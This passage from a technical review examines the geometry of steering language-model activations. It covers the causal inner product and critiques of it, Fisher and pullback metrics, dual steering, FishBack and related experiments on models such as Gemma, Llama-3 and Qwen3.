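As a further check, they plotted the scores of all 32,000 tokens along pairs of steering vectors and found that the two sets of scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts. This isn't independent evidence, because the covariance of the two scores is g₁ᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹g₂ = g₁ᵀC⁻¹g₂, the inner product they had already measured.

### Near-orthogonality by default

Multiplying the unembedding vectors by C^(−1/2) whitens them, which means their covariance becomes the identity. The causal inner product then becomes the ordinary dot product. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used this whitening in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* to study categories such as "animal" and "mammal" in Gemma-2B. They found the orthogonal relations their theory predicts for concepts at different levels of a hierarchy.

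A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, objects that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports three tests with the original code. In the first, words for joy had values spread around zero along the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. The second used five made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and these looked as orthogonal as the animals. The third replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one and still produced the same geometry.

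High dimension explains most of this near-orthogonality. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would generally make the difference between any two tokens exactly orthogonal to the difference between any other two, whatever the tokens meant. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random vectors in n dimensions still have cosines that average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, with n = 2,048, that is 0.022. So we should expect two concepts with no structure to have an inner product near zero.

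Only part of what the plots showed was an artefact. A commenter on the forum post repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got the same shapes, but the random categories lay closer to the centre than the animals did. Park, Choe and colleagues replied to the critics by email with new results from the hierarchy in WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. They also defended the finding about emotions, arguing that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two needn't be anticorrelated. The critics described the shuffled controls in the new results as much better but remained concerned about what the emotion finding implies for steering.

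The criticism also weakens the LLaMA-2 result, since most of its near-zero inner products need no special explanation. The larger inner products among related concepts are better evidence, but shared words could account for part of their size. If all token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" would have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract "accept". Shared French words could likewise explain Park, Choe and Veitch's finding that English-to-French had a large causal inner product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish but was nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish.

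The algebra behind the steering vector still holds despite these criticisms. Even for a nonsensical concept, C⁻¹g widens the chosen gap with the smallest change, as measured by C. The critics showed that orthogonality after whitening is poor evidence that a model has learned a concept. Their concern about opposites matters most for someone who steers with a separate vector for "joy", since adding it would leave sadness unchanged. A vector from sadness to joy avoids this problem, and subtracting it steers toward sadness.

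### When the Euclidean metric is nearly as good

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that the Euclidean inner product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 because of training. They study a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next token. They prove that, for part of the training problem, gradient descent makes the difference between the vectors for two contexts that differ in a concept parallel to the difference between the unembedding vectors for two tokens that differ in the same concept. If this holds for every concept, unrelated concepts also become orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product.

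A difference between contexts is a displacement of λ, whereas a difference of unembedding vectors acts as a probe. If the two are parallel, adding the probe steers in the same direction as adding the displacement, and no correction is needed. In simulations with three to seven concepts, their average cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues also found alignment in LLaMA-2-7B, but the cosines were much lower than in their simulations. They took sentences in two languages and compared the average difference between the sentences' final vectors with the directions of the 27 concepts from the earlier study. The difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with related language concepts. Unrelated concepts were nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, but the earlier objection about high dimension applies here too. In the simulations, concepts that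 depended on each other also had nearly orthogonal directions, so orthogonality didn't reliably indicate that concepts were unrelated.

A direct comparison of the two matrices followed a year later. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, estimate a concept direction from activation differences δ_i, each of which comes from a pair of contrasting prompts. They assume that the differences, once mapped by a matrix Ψ and rescaled to length 1, scatter around one true direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then

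v ∝ Σ_i δ_i / ‖Ψδ_i‖

They computed v for truthfulness and for utility (how pleasant a described situation is) in LLaMA-2 chat models, once with Ψ equal to the identity and once with Ψ = C^(1/2), the matrix that corresponds to the causal inner product. For each concept, the two vectors were very similar to each other and to the plain mean difference, especially from the middle layers onward.

Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the unembedding matrix. In the 7B and 13B models, nearly all the singular values of the centred matrix lie in a narrow range. C is then close to a multiple of the identity, so it stretches most differences by similar amounts. This also fits the Euclidean inner product's reasonably good results in LLaMA-2 and bad results in Gemma-2B.

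The two estimates are also similar because of the formula. Ψ changes only the weight of each difference in the sum, not its direction. The constrained-minimum rule multiplies a probe by M⁻¹, which can change the probe's direction a lot. A probe could therefore depend strongly on the metric even in a model where these two estimates agree. The experiment also did not test whether the choice between the two versions affects behaviour, because the benchmark tables give only one score for the method. On a truthfulness test with the 7B chat model, for example, that score was 59.7%, compared with 58.2% for a direction from principal component analysis.

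### The Fisher metric at the final layer

Keeping a few logit gaps fixed doesn't guarantee that probabilities stay fixed. In their 2026 paper on the softmax, Park and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier work on the causal inner product. The probability of "king" depends on the logits of all tokens, and the same change in a logit matters much more for a likely token than for a very unlikely one. Park and colleagues instead measure the size of a step by the KL divergence.

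Let A(λ) = ln Σ_y exp(w_y·λ), the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The divergence caused by a step d is exactly

KL(p_λ ‖ p_(λ+d)) = A(λ + d) − A(λ) − d·∇A(λ)

The gradient ∇A(λ) is μ = Σ_y p(y)w_y, the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. The matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the same prediction:

F(λ) = Σ_y p(y)(w_y − μ)(w_y − μ)ᵀ

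Expanding A to second order gives KL ≈ ½dᵀF(λ)d, so F is the Fisher metric for λ. The squared length dᵀFd is the variance of the logit changes w_y·d when we draw tokens y from the model's predicted distribution.

The cost matrix of the causal inner product has the same form, but with equal weights:

C = (1/V) Σ_y (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ

where V is the size of the vocabulary and w̄ is the plain average of the unembedding vectors. Setting every p(y) to 1/V turns F into C. So C is the Fisher metric for a prediction that gives every token the same probability, which is the prediction at λ = 0. Actual predictions are far from uniform, because most tokens are nearly impossible in any given context. As a measure of the change in a model's output, C is a proxy metric that ignores the context.

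Its authors had a different purpose for the uniform weights, which was to keep accidental correlations in text out of the geometry. It is also convenient, since one matrix serves for every prompt, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on it. The cost of ignoring the context is easy to see in an example with four tokens and the unembedding vectors

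father (0, 0), friend (1, 0), boss (0, 1), mother (1, 1)

The probe for male to female is w_mother − w_father = (1, 1). Here C is a multiple of the identity, so the causal inner product gives the step (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that the model's prediction is concentrated on "father" and "friend". The two metrics then give these logit changes for the same change in the father/mother gap:

| Token | Probability | Logit change with C | Logit change with F |
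|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| friend | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| boss | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| mother | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The step with C raises "friend" and "boss" equally. The step with F barely changes "friend", which has nearly half the probability, and raises "boss" instead, which causes little KL divergence because "boss" is so unlikely. By the formula for the extra KL divergence from using a proxy, the step with C causes 3.7 times as much KL divergence as the step with F when the steps are small.

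But the same example shows why we shouldn't follow a single Fisher step too far. If we keep going in that direction until "mother" is likely, "boss" becomes likely too, since its logit rises almost as fast. By then the original F no longer measures how much a further step changes the output distribution, because it was computed with the old probability of "boss". Larger interventions require recomputing F along the way.

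### Dual steering

Dual steering handles this by moving in a straight line in other coordinates. Park and colleagues assign to each λ a second vector, the average unembedding vector of its prediction:

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ_y p(y)w_y

They call this the dual map. If F is always invertible, each λ corresponds to exactly one φ, and both describe the same prediction.

Straight lines in λ and in φ pass through different predictions. Halfway between two values of λ, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. This favours tokens that are likely at both ends over tokens that are likely at only one. Halfway between two values of φ, the average unembedding vector matches that of an equal mixture of the two predictions, so outputs typical of each end remain likely. Park and colleagues illustrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions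 to images. Between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the midpoint in λ strongly favours an image of a black-and-white dog, while the midpoint in φ keeps both the black dog and the white dog likely.

A probe β is the same kind of object as an unembedding vector, since both act on λ through an inner product. It therefore makes sense to add β to φ, and dual steering does exactly that:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ

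A small step Δλ changes φ by F(λ)Δλ, so adding εβ to φ requires Δλ = εF(λ)⁻¹β. This is the constrained-minimum rule with the Fisher metric, applied repeatedly with F recalculated at each new λ.

The first half of the theorem guarantees that dual steering brings the probe's score to a target value c with the least KL divergence from the original prediction, whenever a minimum exists. We minimise KL(p_(λ_0) ‖ p_λ) over λ subject to β·λ = c. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0), and the gradient of the constraint is β. The two must be parallel at a minimum, so φ(λ) = φ(λ_0) + tβ for some t, which is the path dual steering follows. This holds for targets far from the starting point and for any β, even if the probe measures nothing useful.

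The second half, on off-target change, needs two further assumptions. The first is that the probe gives the exact probability of the concept, P(W = 1) = σ(β·λ + b), for every λ. The second is that the prediction is concept-factorisable, meaning that every pair of tokens that differ only in the concept splits its combined probability in the same ratio. If "mother" has 80% of the combined probability of "father" and "mother", then "queen" must have 80% of the combined probability of "king" and "queen". Tokens outside the pairs have their own probabilities and play no part in the concept.

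Let m₀ be the total probability of all the pairs in the original prediction. Let P^W be the split within pairs, and P^Z the distribution that counts each pair as one item. Under these assumptions the KL divergence divides into two parts:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = m₀ KL(P₀^W ‖ P^W) + KL(P₀^Z ‖ P^Z)

The first part, the intended change, is the same for every λ with β·λ = c, because m₀ depends only on the original prediction and the probe's score fixes P^W. Minimising the whole divergence therefore minimises the second part, the off-target change.

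In the earlier "He is my" example, the first part is the same for both steering vectors, and the second vector's total is larger only because of its off-target change.

Factorisation is a strong assumption for a real vocabulary. A context about a monarch might make "queen" far more likely than "king" and still favour "father" over "mother". Unless the split is the same in every pair, a method that minimises the total KL divergence can reduce the intended and off-target parts together, or increase one to reduce the other, so the theorem no longer guarantees the smallest off-target change. Park and colleagues point out that the two steering methods differ even without factorisation, and rely on experiments to show that dual steering still does better.

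**Directions from pairs of inputs.** One might expect a mirror image of the theorem for a direction that comes from contexts. The difference between the λ for "She is the" and the λ for "He is the" is a displacement, so adding it to λ involves no mismatch. Call it δ. Adding δ does minimise a KL divergence, but in the reverse order, KL(p ‖ p₀), among predictions with the same value of δ·φ. This reverse divergence divides into

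m KL(P^W ‖ P₀^W) + KL(P^Z ‖ P₀^Z)

where m is the total probability of the pairs after steering. Because m can now change, moving probability out of the pairs makes the first part smaller. In the "He is my" example, suppose that we require mother's share of the pair to reach 0.8 and minimise the reverse divergence. The combined probability of "father" and "mother" falls from 0.50 to about 0.30, and "friend" and "boss" take up the difference. So even a direction of the right type can shift probability to unrelated words.

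### Experiments on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with adding the same direction to λ, which they call Euclidean steering. For Gemma-3-4B, they collected more than 300 pairs of tokens for changes such as verb to third person, verb to past tense and English to French. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of web text and took the final vectors from the first 256 positions of each. For each concept, they kept the contexts whose three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They used some of these contexts to compute the directions and the rest for testing.

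They computed each direction in two ways, as a mean difference of λ and as a mean difference of φ. Used as probes, both separated the test contexts well. Starting from contexts without the target concept, they steered until its probability within the pairs reached 0.9999. To match the comparison on the intended effect, they measured three things at each level of this probability: the total probability of the pairs, the KL divergence of P^Z from its original value, and how far the ranking of the off-target items had shifted.

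The MetaCLIP-2 experiments used the same design with images in place of tokens. Here λ is the vector for a caption, and the image vectors serve as unembedding vectors in a softmax over a fixed set of images. Park and colleagues used photographs from the COCO dataset and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. For the change from cat to dog, an image of a cat with a bicycle pairs with an image of a dog with a bicycle. An image of both animals has no partner, so its probability should stay the same.

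Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better than Euclidean steering on all three measures, for both Gemma and MetaCLIP-2 and with both kinds of direction. For example, when the caption "a photo of one cat" was steered toward "dog", Euclidean steering made the image with both animals the most probable partway through, whereas dual steering moved probability directly from the cat images to the matching dog images. Park and colleagues present these results as curves over the range of concept probabilities and don't give a single typical ratio for the advantage.

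Part of this result follows from the setup, since dual steering minimises a KL divergence and one of the measures is a closely related KL divergence. The experiments also show that the advantage remains when practice departs from the theory. For example, the probes did not satisfy the theorem's assumption. At the same probe score, contexts reached by dual steering usually had a lower concept probability than natural contexts.

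The algorithm also departs from an exact straight line in φ. Since φ is a weighted average of unembedding vectors, it can never leave the region that those vectors enclose, and φ(λ_0) + tβ eventually does. A related problem can arise at the very start. If only "father" and "uncle" have any appreciable probability, F contains almost no variation between male and female words, and F⁻¹β is undefined or extremely large. Park and colleagues therefore use damping and solve

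(F(λ) + αI)v = β

with α = 0.005, then take a step of fixed length along v and repeat. Where F is much smaller than α, this is close to Euclidean steering. The first steps tend to spread the probability over more tokens, after which F contains more of the variation that the probe needs. In the measurements, the change in φ was at first poorly aligned with β, became better aligned as steering went on, and got worse again near the edge of the region.

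This takes far more computation than adding a fixed vector, because F changes at each step. Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most likely ones and solve the equation approximately in 20 iterations, without forming the full matrix.

With the mean difference of λ, Euclidean steering kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant for several concepts and kept the off-target KL divergence low, though the ranking of off-target items could still shift considerably. These results agree with the distinction between probes and displacements, since a mean difference of λ, unlike one of φ, is a displacement. They also show that the leakage predicted for directions from input pairs doesn't always occur. Park and colleagues suggest that Euclidean steering works when nearly all the probability already lies on tokens in the pairs. The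 Gemma test selected contexts close to this condition, so it provides little evidence about contexts in which the model was not about to express the concept.

Dual steering applies only at the final layer, where λ goes directly into the softmax. By then the model has finished its other computation for the next token, so a change affects only which token is chosen and, through that token, later positions. Most steering takes place in earlier layers, where F can measure a displacement only after one has worked out what the remaining layers do to it.

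## Carrying the output metric back to earlier layers

The chain rule of calculus turns the Fisher metric at the final layer into a metric at any earlier layer.

### The pullback metric

Let h be the activation at the layer where we steer. Let f stand for everything the model does to h on the way to the final vector λ, with the rest of the text fixed. A small displacement d then changes λ by

f(h + d) − f(h) ≈ Jd

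Here J is the Jacobian of f, whereas the earlier J gave the change in the logits. Let H be the Fisher metric at λ, which we called F(λ) before. A change Δλ causes a KL divergence of about ½ΔλᵀHΔλ, and putting Jd in place of Δλ gives

KL ≈ ½(Jd)ᵀH(Jd) = ½dᵀGd, with G = JᵀHJ

The matrix G is the pullback Fisher metric. Since β·(Jd) = (Jᵀβ)·d, a probe β on λ corresponds to the probe q = Jᵀβ at the earlier layer, and the constrained-minimum rule gives a step along G⁻¹Jᵀβ. At the final layer, J is the identity, so G equals H and the rule gives a small step of dual steering.

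Suppose λ has two entries and the prediction responds equally to both, so H is the identity, but the later layers multiply the second entry of h by 10. Then J = diag(1, 10) and G = diag(1, 100). This is the metric from the earlier example, where the Euclidean step's squared length under G was 25.5 times the minimum. Using H at the earlier layer without J would mean using the Euclidean metric there.

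The later layers are nonlinear, but their curvature affects the KL divergence only at third order in d. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared the divergence predicted by ½dᵀGd with the actual divergence for small steps at three depths in 11 models. The ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

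### Why the metric is nearly singular

Only a few directions in a typical activation have much effect on the next prediction. One reason is that H, the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction, has few large eigenvalues. If only k tokens had any probability, H would have rank at most k − 1. Real predictions leave a little probability on thousands of other tokens, so most eigenvalues of H are tiny but not zero. In Picozzi's measurements on natural text, the five largest eigenvalues made up 55% of the sum of all of them.

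The later layers can add to the unevenness. If A is the Jacobian of a single layer, the metric below that layer is AᵀGA, where G is the metric above it. Uneven stretching can accumulate from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues show that if each layer adds at most 10% of a displacement's length to the stream, the metric's condition number can grow by a factor of up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5, per layer. Exact zeros don't accumulate, because the residual stream carries a displacement past the layer even when layer normalisation ignores its direction entirely.

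Wang and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 Small suggest that most of the range between the largest and smallest eigenvalues is already present near the output, since the condition number grew by less than a factor of two from layer 11 back to layer 3. The number of directions that share the effect changed more. The effective rank, which is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy, fell from 131 to 18 out of 768. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although the team could compute it for those models only within the 50 or so strongest directions.

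Inverting such a matrix magnifies small errors. Picozzi computed the same steering directions in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic for a few prompts, and the cosines between the two versions ranged from 0.06 to 0.54.

### Damping and the reference metric

With the damped metric G + αI, the rule divides the component of q along an eigenvector with eigenvalue g by g + α instead of g. This changes little when g is much larger than α, but the directions where g is much smaller are all divided by roughly α, so the rule treats them alike, as the Euclidean metric would.

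To see how much difference this makes, take G = diag(1, 10⁻⁷), which has a condition number of ten million, and a probe with only 1% of its squared length along the second entry, q = (0.995, 0.1). For a change of 1 in the probe's score, the rule gives:

| Damping α | Displacement d | Length of d | Saving over the Euclidean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.00001, 10.0) | 10.0 | 99,000 times |
| 0.001 | (0.09, 9.10) | 9.1 | 121 times |
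| 0.01 | (0.50, 5.05) | 5.1 | 4.0 times |
| 0.1 | (0.90, 1.00) | 1.3 | 1.2 times |
| Euclidean step | (0.995, 0.10) | 1.0 | 1 |

The last column divides dᵀGd for the Euclidean step by dᵀGd for each displacement. Without damping, the reduction in dᵀGd is very large, but the step is ten times as long as the Euclidean one and goes almost entirely in a direction along which the output hardly responds to small changes. G describes only small changes, so we can't tell from it whether the output stays that unresponsive over such a long step. Damping keeps the step shorter but loses most of the reduction that G predicts.

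Picozzi proves a general version of this. If a step's squared length is measured in the damped metric G + αI, the Euclidean step's excess over the minimum never rises as α increases, and it tends to zero. Picozzi usually sets α to 1% of the largest eigenvalue of G, which keeps the damped metric's condition number at or below 101. By the Kantorovich bound, the Euclidean step's squared length is then at most about 26 times the minimum under that metric.

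The identity in G + αI is a second metric, and it largely determines the step wherever G is small. More generally, the damped metric is G + αR, where R is the reference metric. Like G, R has to change with the coordinates to keep the step the same. Picozzi checked this on 12 prompts at the final layer of Pythia-410M, using changes of coordinates with condition numbers up to 100. Transforming R along with G reproduced the original direction to within 10⁻¹². Using the identity in the new coordinates instead gave a direction that differed from the original by a median of 123% of the original's length, and by at least 54%.

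The test confirms the algebra but doesn't justify using the identity as the reference. Transforming R only preserves the preference for the original coordinates, and Picozzi calls the original identity "not a canonical choice". The study names two alternatives, an output Fisher metric aggregated over contexts and a data-Mahalanobis metric, which is the inverse covariance of the activations. Both transform correctly when recomputed in new coordinates, so neither favours the original ones. They would fill the gaps in G differently. An aggregated Fisher metric penalises steps that would change predictions in other contexts, while the Mahalanobis metric penalises steps in directions in which activations vary little. Picozzi's steering experiments use the identity, as do those of Wang and colleagues, so we can't tell from their results which reference steers best.

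### FishBack on three models

FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the damped pullback metric in 30 steps and recomputes the direction after each one. They tested it on three concepts, each a change of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They took the contexts from web text, using 50 per concept for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 for Qwen3-8B. As in the test of dual steering on Gemma, the verb pairs had at least 70% of the probability in every context. Wang and colleagues matched the methods on the target form's share of the pairs' probability, at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

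For GPT-2 Small they computed G exactly. At 8 billion parameters this would take thousands of passes through the model at every step, so they compute only products Gv, in three stages:

- They run the later layers on h + εv and h − εv and divide the difference between the results by 2ε, which gives Jv.
- They multiply by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
- They apply Jᵀ with one backward pass.

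A randomised algorithm uses 140 such products to recover about 50 of the strongest directions of G, and the method inverts the damped metric only within those directions. The method also keeps the first J for all 30 steps while updating H and the probe. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave worse results.

The baselines were contrastive activation addition, the two-prompt method of Turner and colleagues, inference-time intervention, ReFT (which learns its intervention by training) and Representation Surgery (which fits an affine change to the activations). The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, with the early and middle layers pooled for the two larger models:

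| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Two-prompt activation addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack had lower divergence than each single baseline in 69% to 94% of cases, and lower divergence than the best of the five in about two thirds of cases. But two-prompt activation addition reached only 13% of its targets in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, and the comparison excludes missed targets, so its ratio there covers only the cases where it worked.

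The baselines differ from FishBack in more than the metric. They add one fixed direction to every prompt, while FishBack computes a new direction for each prompt and each step. To isolate the metric, Wang and colleagues ran their own method again with G replaced by the identity:

| Euclidean version against FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of off-target KL | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
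| Middle half of cases | 1.03 to 1.82 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 1.38 to 4.84 |
| FishBack lower | 80% | 70% | 87% |
| Cases | 366 | 236 | 165 |

This is the study's most direct evidence that the choice of metric matters at middle layers. The typical gain is moderate and varies a lot between cases. On Llama-3-8B, the Euclidean version did better in three out of ten cases.

In another test, Wang and colleagues kept H but left out J, which means using the final layer's metric at an earlier layer. This caused more off-target change than the pullback metric at every layer of GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, with median ratios from 1.35 to 3.56. The differences on Llama-3-8B weren't statistically significant. On the two larger models, H barely turned the step away from q, with median cosines of 0.90 to 0.95. On GPT-2 Small, H did turn the step, but it did worse than the Euclidean version at three of the four layers.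 So a metric that is correct at the output can be a poor proxy a few layers earlier. The ratio was also higher near the output, where J should matter least, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

### Why the measured gain is so much smaller than the ceiling

The condition numbers in GPT-2 Small would allow the Euclidean step to cost more than ten million times the minimum, yet the median ratio was 1.30. Wang and colleagues explain the gap by how the probe lies relative to the eigenvectors of G. They rewrite the price of a proxy as

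price = 1 + Var(b) / (mean of b)²

For the Euclidean metric, the numbers b are the eigenvalues of G, each weighted in proportion to the squared component of q along its eigenvector, divided by the eigenvalue. If q lies along a single eigenvector, the variance is zero and the penalty factor is 1.

Alignment alone probably doesn't explain a ratio as low as 1.30, because the alignment would have to be almost perfect. In the example with a condition number of ten million, putting 1% of the probe's squared length in the flat direction gave a ratio of 99,000. Putting just three parts in a hundred million there would be enough to give a ratio of 1.3.

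The way FishBack builds its step probably explains more. The damped solution can be almost perpendicular to q, which means that a very long step is necessary to reach the target. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the angle. They keep only the part of the solution at right angles to q, scale it to length 1 as a vector u, and apply

d = c·q/‖q‖ + √(1 − c²)·u

with c = 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models. The Euclidean version keeps only the first term. For a given change in the probe's score, d is then always 1/c times as long as the Euclidean step, or 3.3 and 2 times as long. In the example above, this rule would reduce the saving from 99,000 times to 2.2 times with c = 0.3 and to 1.5 times with c = 0.5, even without any damping.

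Because the angle is fixed, the comparison with the Euclidean version also doesn't test the optimal step. In layers 3 and 6 of GPT-2 Small, the solution had median cosines of 0.13 and 0.19 with q, so the rule moved the step back toward q. On the larger models, the cosines were between 0.68 and 0.87, and the rule turned the step further from q than the solution was. The ratios of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 therefore show that adding part of the correction helps, but they don't measure how much the full correction would save.

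About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the gain over the Euclidean version was no longer significant. Across all the comparison methods, including the Euclidean version, only one of 18 combinations of concept and method was significant in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, and two of 18 in layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more even metric. That explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where the condition number fell from 120,000 in layer 6 to 2,900 in layer 27. It fits Llama-3-8B less well, because the condition number was about 4,000 in layer 16, where 10 of 18 combinations were significant, and 3,900 in layer 24. Even a condition number of 3,900 would allow a ratio of nearly 1,000, so the ceiling can't have limited the gain.

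Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the probe aligns with directions that G weights heavily. In the deepest layers, this alignment predicted which cases gained most from the correction, with rank correlations of 0.50 for Llama-3-8B and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B. The correlations were near zero in the early layers and −0.41 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, which they call unexplained. The GPT-2 figures rest on at most 28 cases per layer. Alignment seems to matter, but it doesn't account for the results as a whole.

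The metric describes small changes, but raising the target form's share from 0.3 to 0.9 is a large one, an increase of about 3 in log-odds. Recomputing the metric helps, but the experiments on the larger models use the original J throughout. Their solution also uses only about 50 of the strongest directions of G, which excludes most of the flat directions, where steps would change the output least.

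On Qwen3-8B, the Euclidean version reached only 36% of its targets in layer 6 and 23% in layer 18, compared with 75% and 68% for FishBack. The ratio of 2.45 therefore comes from 165 of 600 cases, and the excluded cases could have been more or less favourable to FishBack. Wang and colleagues say the Euclidean version moved too slowly toward the target. This explanation is odd because, for small steps, q is the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length.

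G measures the change in the whole prediction, while the reported divergence covers only tokens outside the verb pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that the two nearly agree when the verb pairs have little of the probability, and say this is true in their contexts. But they selected contexts in which the pairs had at least 70% of the probability. In these contexts, much of what G is meant to preserve is the choice between verbs, such as "run" and "walk", which the reported divergence leaves out. The reported divergence could therefore understate the benefit of using G.

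The test also requires concepts that a single token can express, such as a verb ending, which excludes honesty and politeness. Off-target KL can also miss changes in behaviour that develops over many tokens.

### Larger savings with the full step

Picozzi applied the damped solution itself, without fixing its angle to q. The objective was the difference in log-probability between two continuations, which can be several tokens long. For each case the study first computed a predicted saving,

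predicted saving = cost of q / cost of (G + αI)⁻¹q

where the cost of a vector u is uᵀGu/(qᵀu)², its squared length under G per unit of squared change in the objective. The last column of the damping table is this quantity.

The experiment covered 11 models from six families, three objectives and three depths. Picozzi sized the two steps to change the objective equally, then compared the KL divergence each caused in the output. Across 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted reduction in divergence was 0.967. The Euclidean step caused more divergence on average at every depth tested, but the gap again narrowed toward the output, from 11.8 times as much a quarter of the way through the model to 11.1 times at the halfway point and 6.6 times at three quarters.

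These savings are much larger than FishBack's, and several differences could be responsible. Picozzi used the full damped step, a different amount of damping, smaller models and a penalty that covers the whole output. The steps were also small, and as they grew tenfold, the measured saving fell from 92% to 76% of the prediction, partly because the later layers are curved. When Picozzi computed the third-order term in the KL divergence on four prompts in Pythia-410M, including the network's curvature reduced the average error in that term from 0.345 to 0.018.

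Recomputing the Fisher direction after every step keeps its advantage over somewhat longer distances. In a test on 16 models, Picozzi recomputed both the Fisher and the Euclidean direction this way until the log-odds had changed by up to 0.4. The Euclidean paths accumulated between 11 and 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher paths, depending on the model, objective and target. These totals are sums over the short steps, not the divergence between the first and last predictions. The distance covered was also small, since a change of 0.4 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

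A test on stored facts involved a larger change. For each of 30 facts in GPT-2, Picozzi computed one Fisher and one Euclidean displacement, scaled both to shift the log-odds of a new answer over the old one by 5, and reused them unchanged. The Euclidean version caused 10.6 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4). The Fisher advantage can therefore persist under a substantial intervention, at least for this kind of edit in a small model.

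### One vector for many prompts

G depends on the prompt, but people usually want one reusable steering vector. Picozzi computed such vectors from four prompts per objective, using G averaged over four other prompts whose continuations the intervention was meant to preserve. The objectives were to make the model prefer true statements and to reduce sycophancy, in four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On eight new prompts per objective, the vectors moved the average log-odds in the intended direction in all 24 settings.

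When the methods had equal effect on the prompts used to compute the vector, Euclidean steering changed the protected continuations 2.9 to 6.3 times as much as steering with G averaged over the protected prompts. Averaging G over the steered prompts instead caused at least 2.1 times as much change. The choice of contexts therefore matters, because a metric computed from the prompts one wants to steer only approximates the effect on the text one wants to preserve. But the protected continuations followed the same four prompts that supplied the metric, so this isn't a test on unseen neutral text. The effect on the new prompts was sometimes very small, with an average change in log-odds as low as 0.013, and Picozzi didn't equalize that effect across methods.

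The study also steered two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, using separate vectors for each prompt. At equal average change in the objective, Fisher steps had lower off-target KL divergence than Euclidean steps, by a factor of 8 to 74 for sycophancy, 30 to 190 for true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 for writing style. A 20-item multiple-choice check of the models' abilities showed no difference between the two methods. So small a test could have missed a modest difference, but reductions in KL divergence this large evidently don't always affect a model's answers.

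### From one token to a whole response

The pullback metric measures the effect on a single prediction. Changing one token also changes the input for the next prediction, so small effects can build up. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the measurement to a whole response. They steer just before the unembedding matrix, where J is the identity, and add a separate vector u_t at each position t. They look for vectors that get a high reward from an outside scorer while keeping the distribution of responses close to the original, rather than aiming for a fixed change in a probe.

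The KL divergence between the steered and the original distribution of responses is a sum over positions:

KL = Σ_t E[KL at position t]

where E averages over the text that the steered model might have written up to that point. Changing u_t affects this sum in two ways. It changes the prediction at position t directly, and it changes which texts the model continues from afterwards. Entesari and colleagues show that the gradient of the divergence splits exactly into these two parts. The direct part is the average of F_t(u_t)u_t, where F_t(u_t) is the Fisher metric of the steered prediction. The indirect part is hard to estimate because it requires sampling whole responses and varies a lot between samples.

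Their method, MISVO, drops the indirect part and freezes the Fisher metric. It averages the unsteered metric F_t(0) over responses from the original model, which gives a fixed matrix F̄_t for each position, and then maximises

expected reward − (w/2) Σ_t u_tᵀF̄_t u_t

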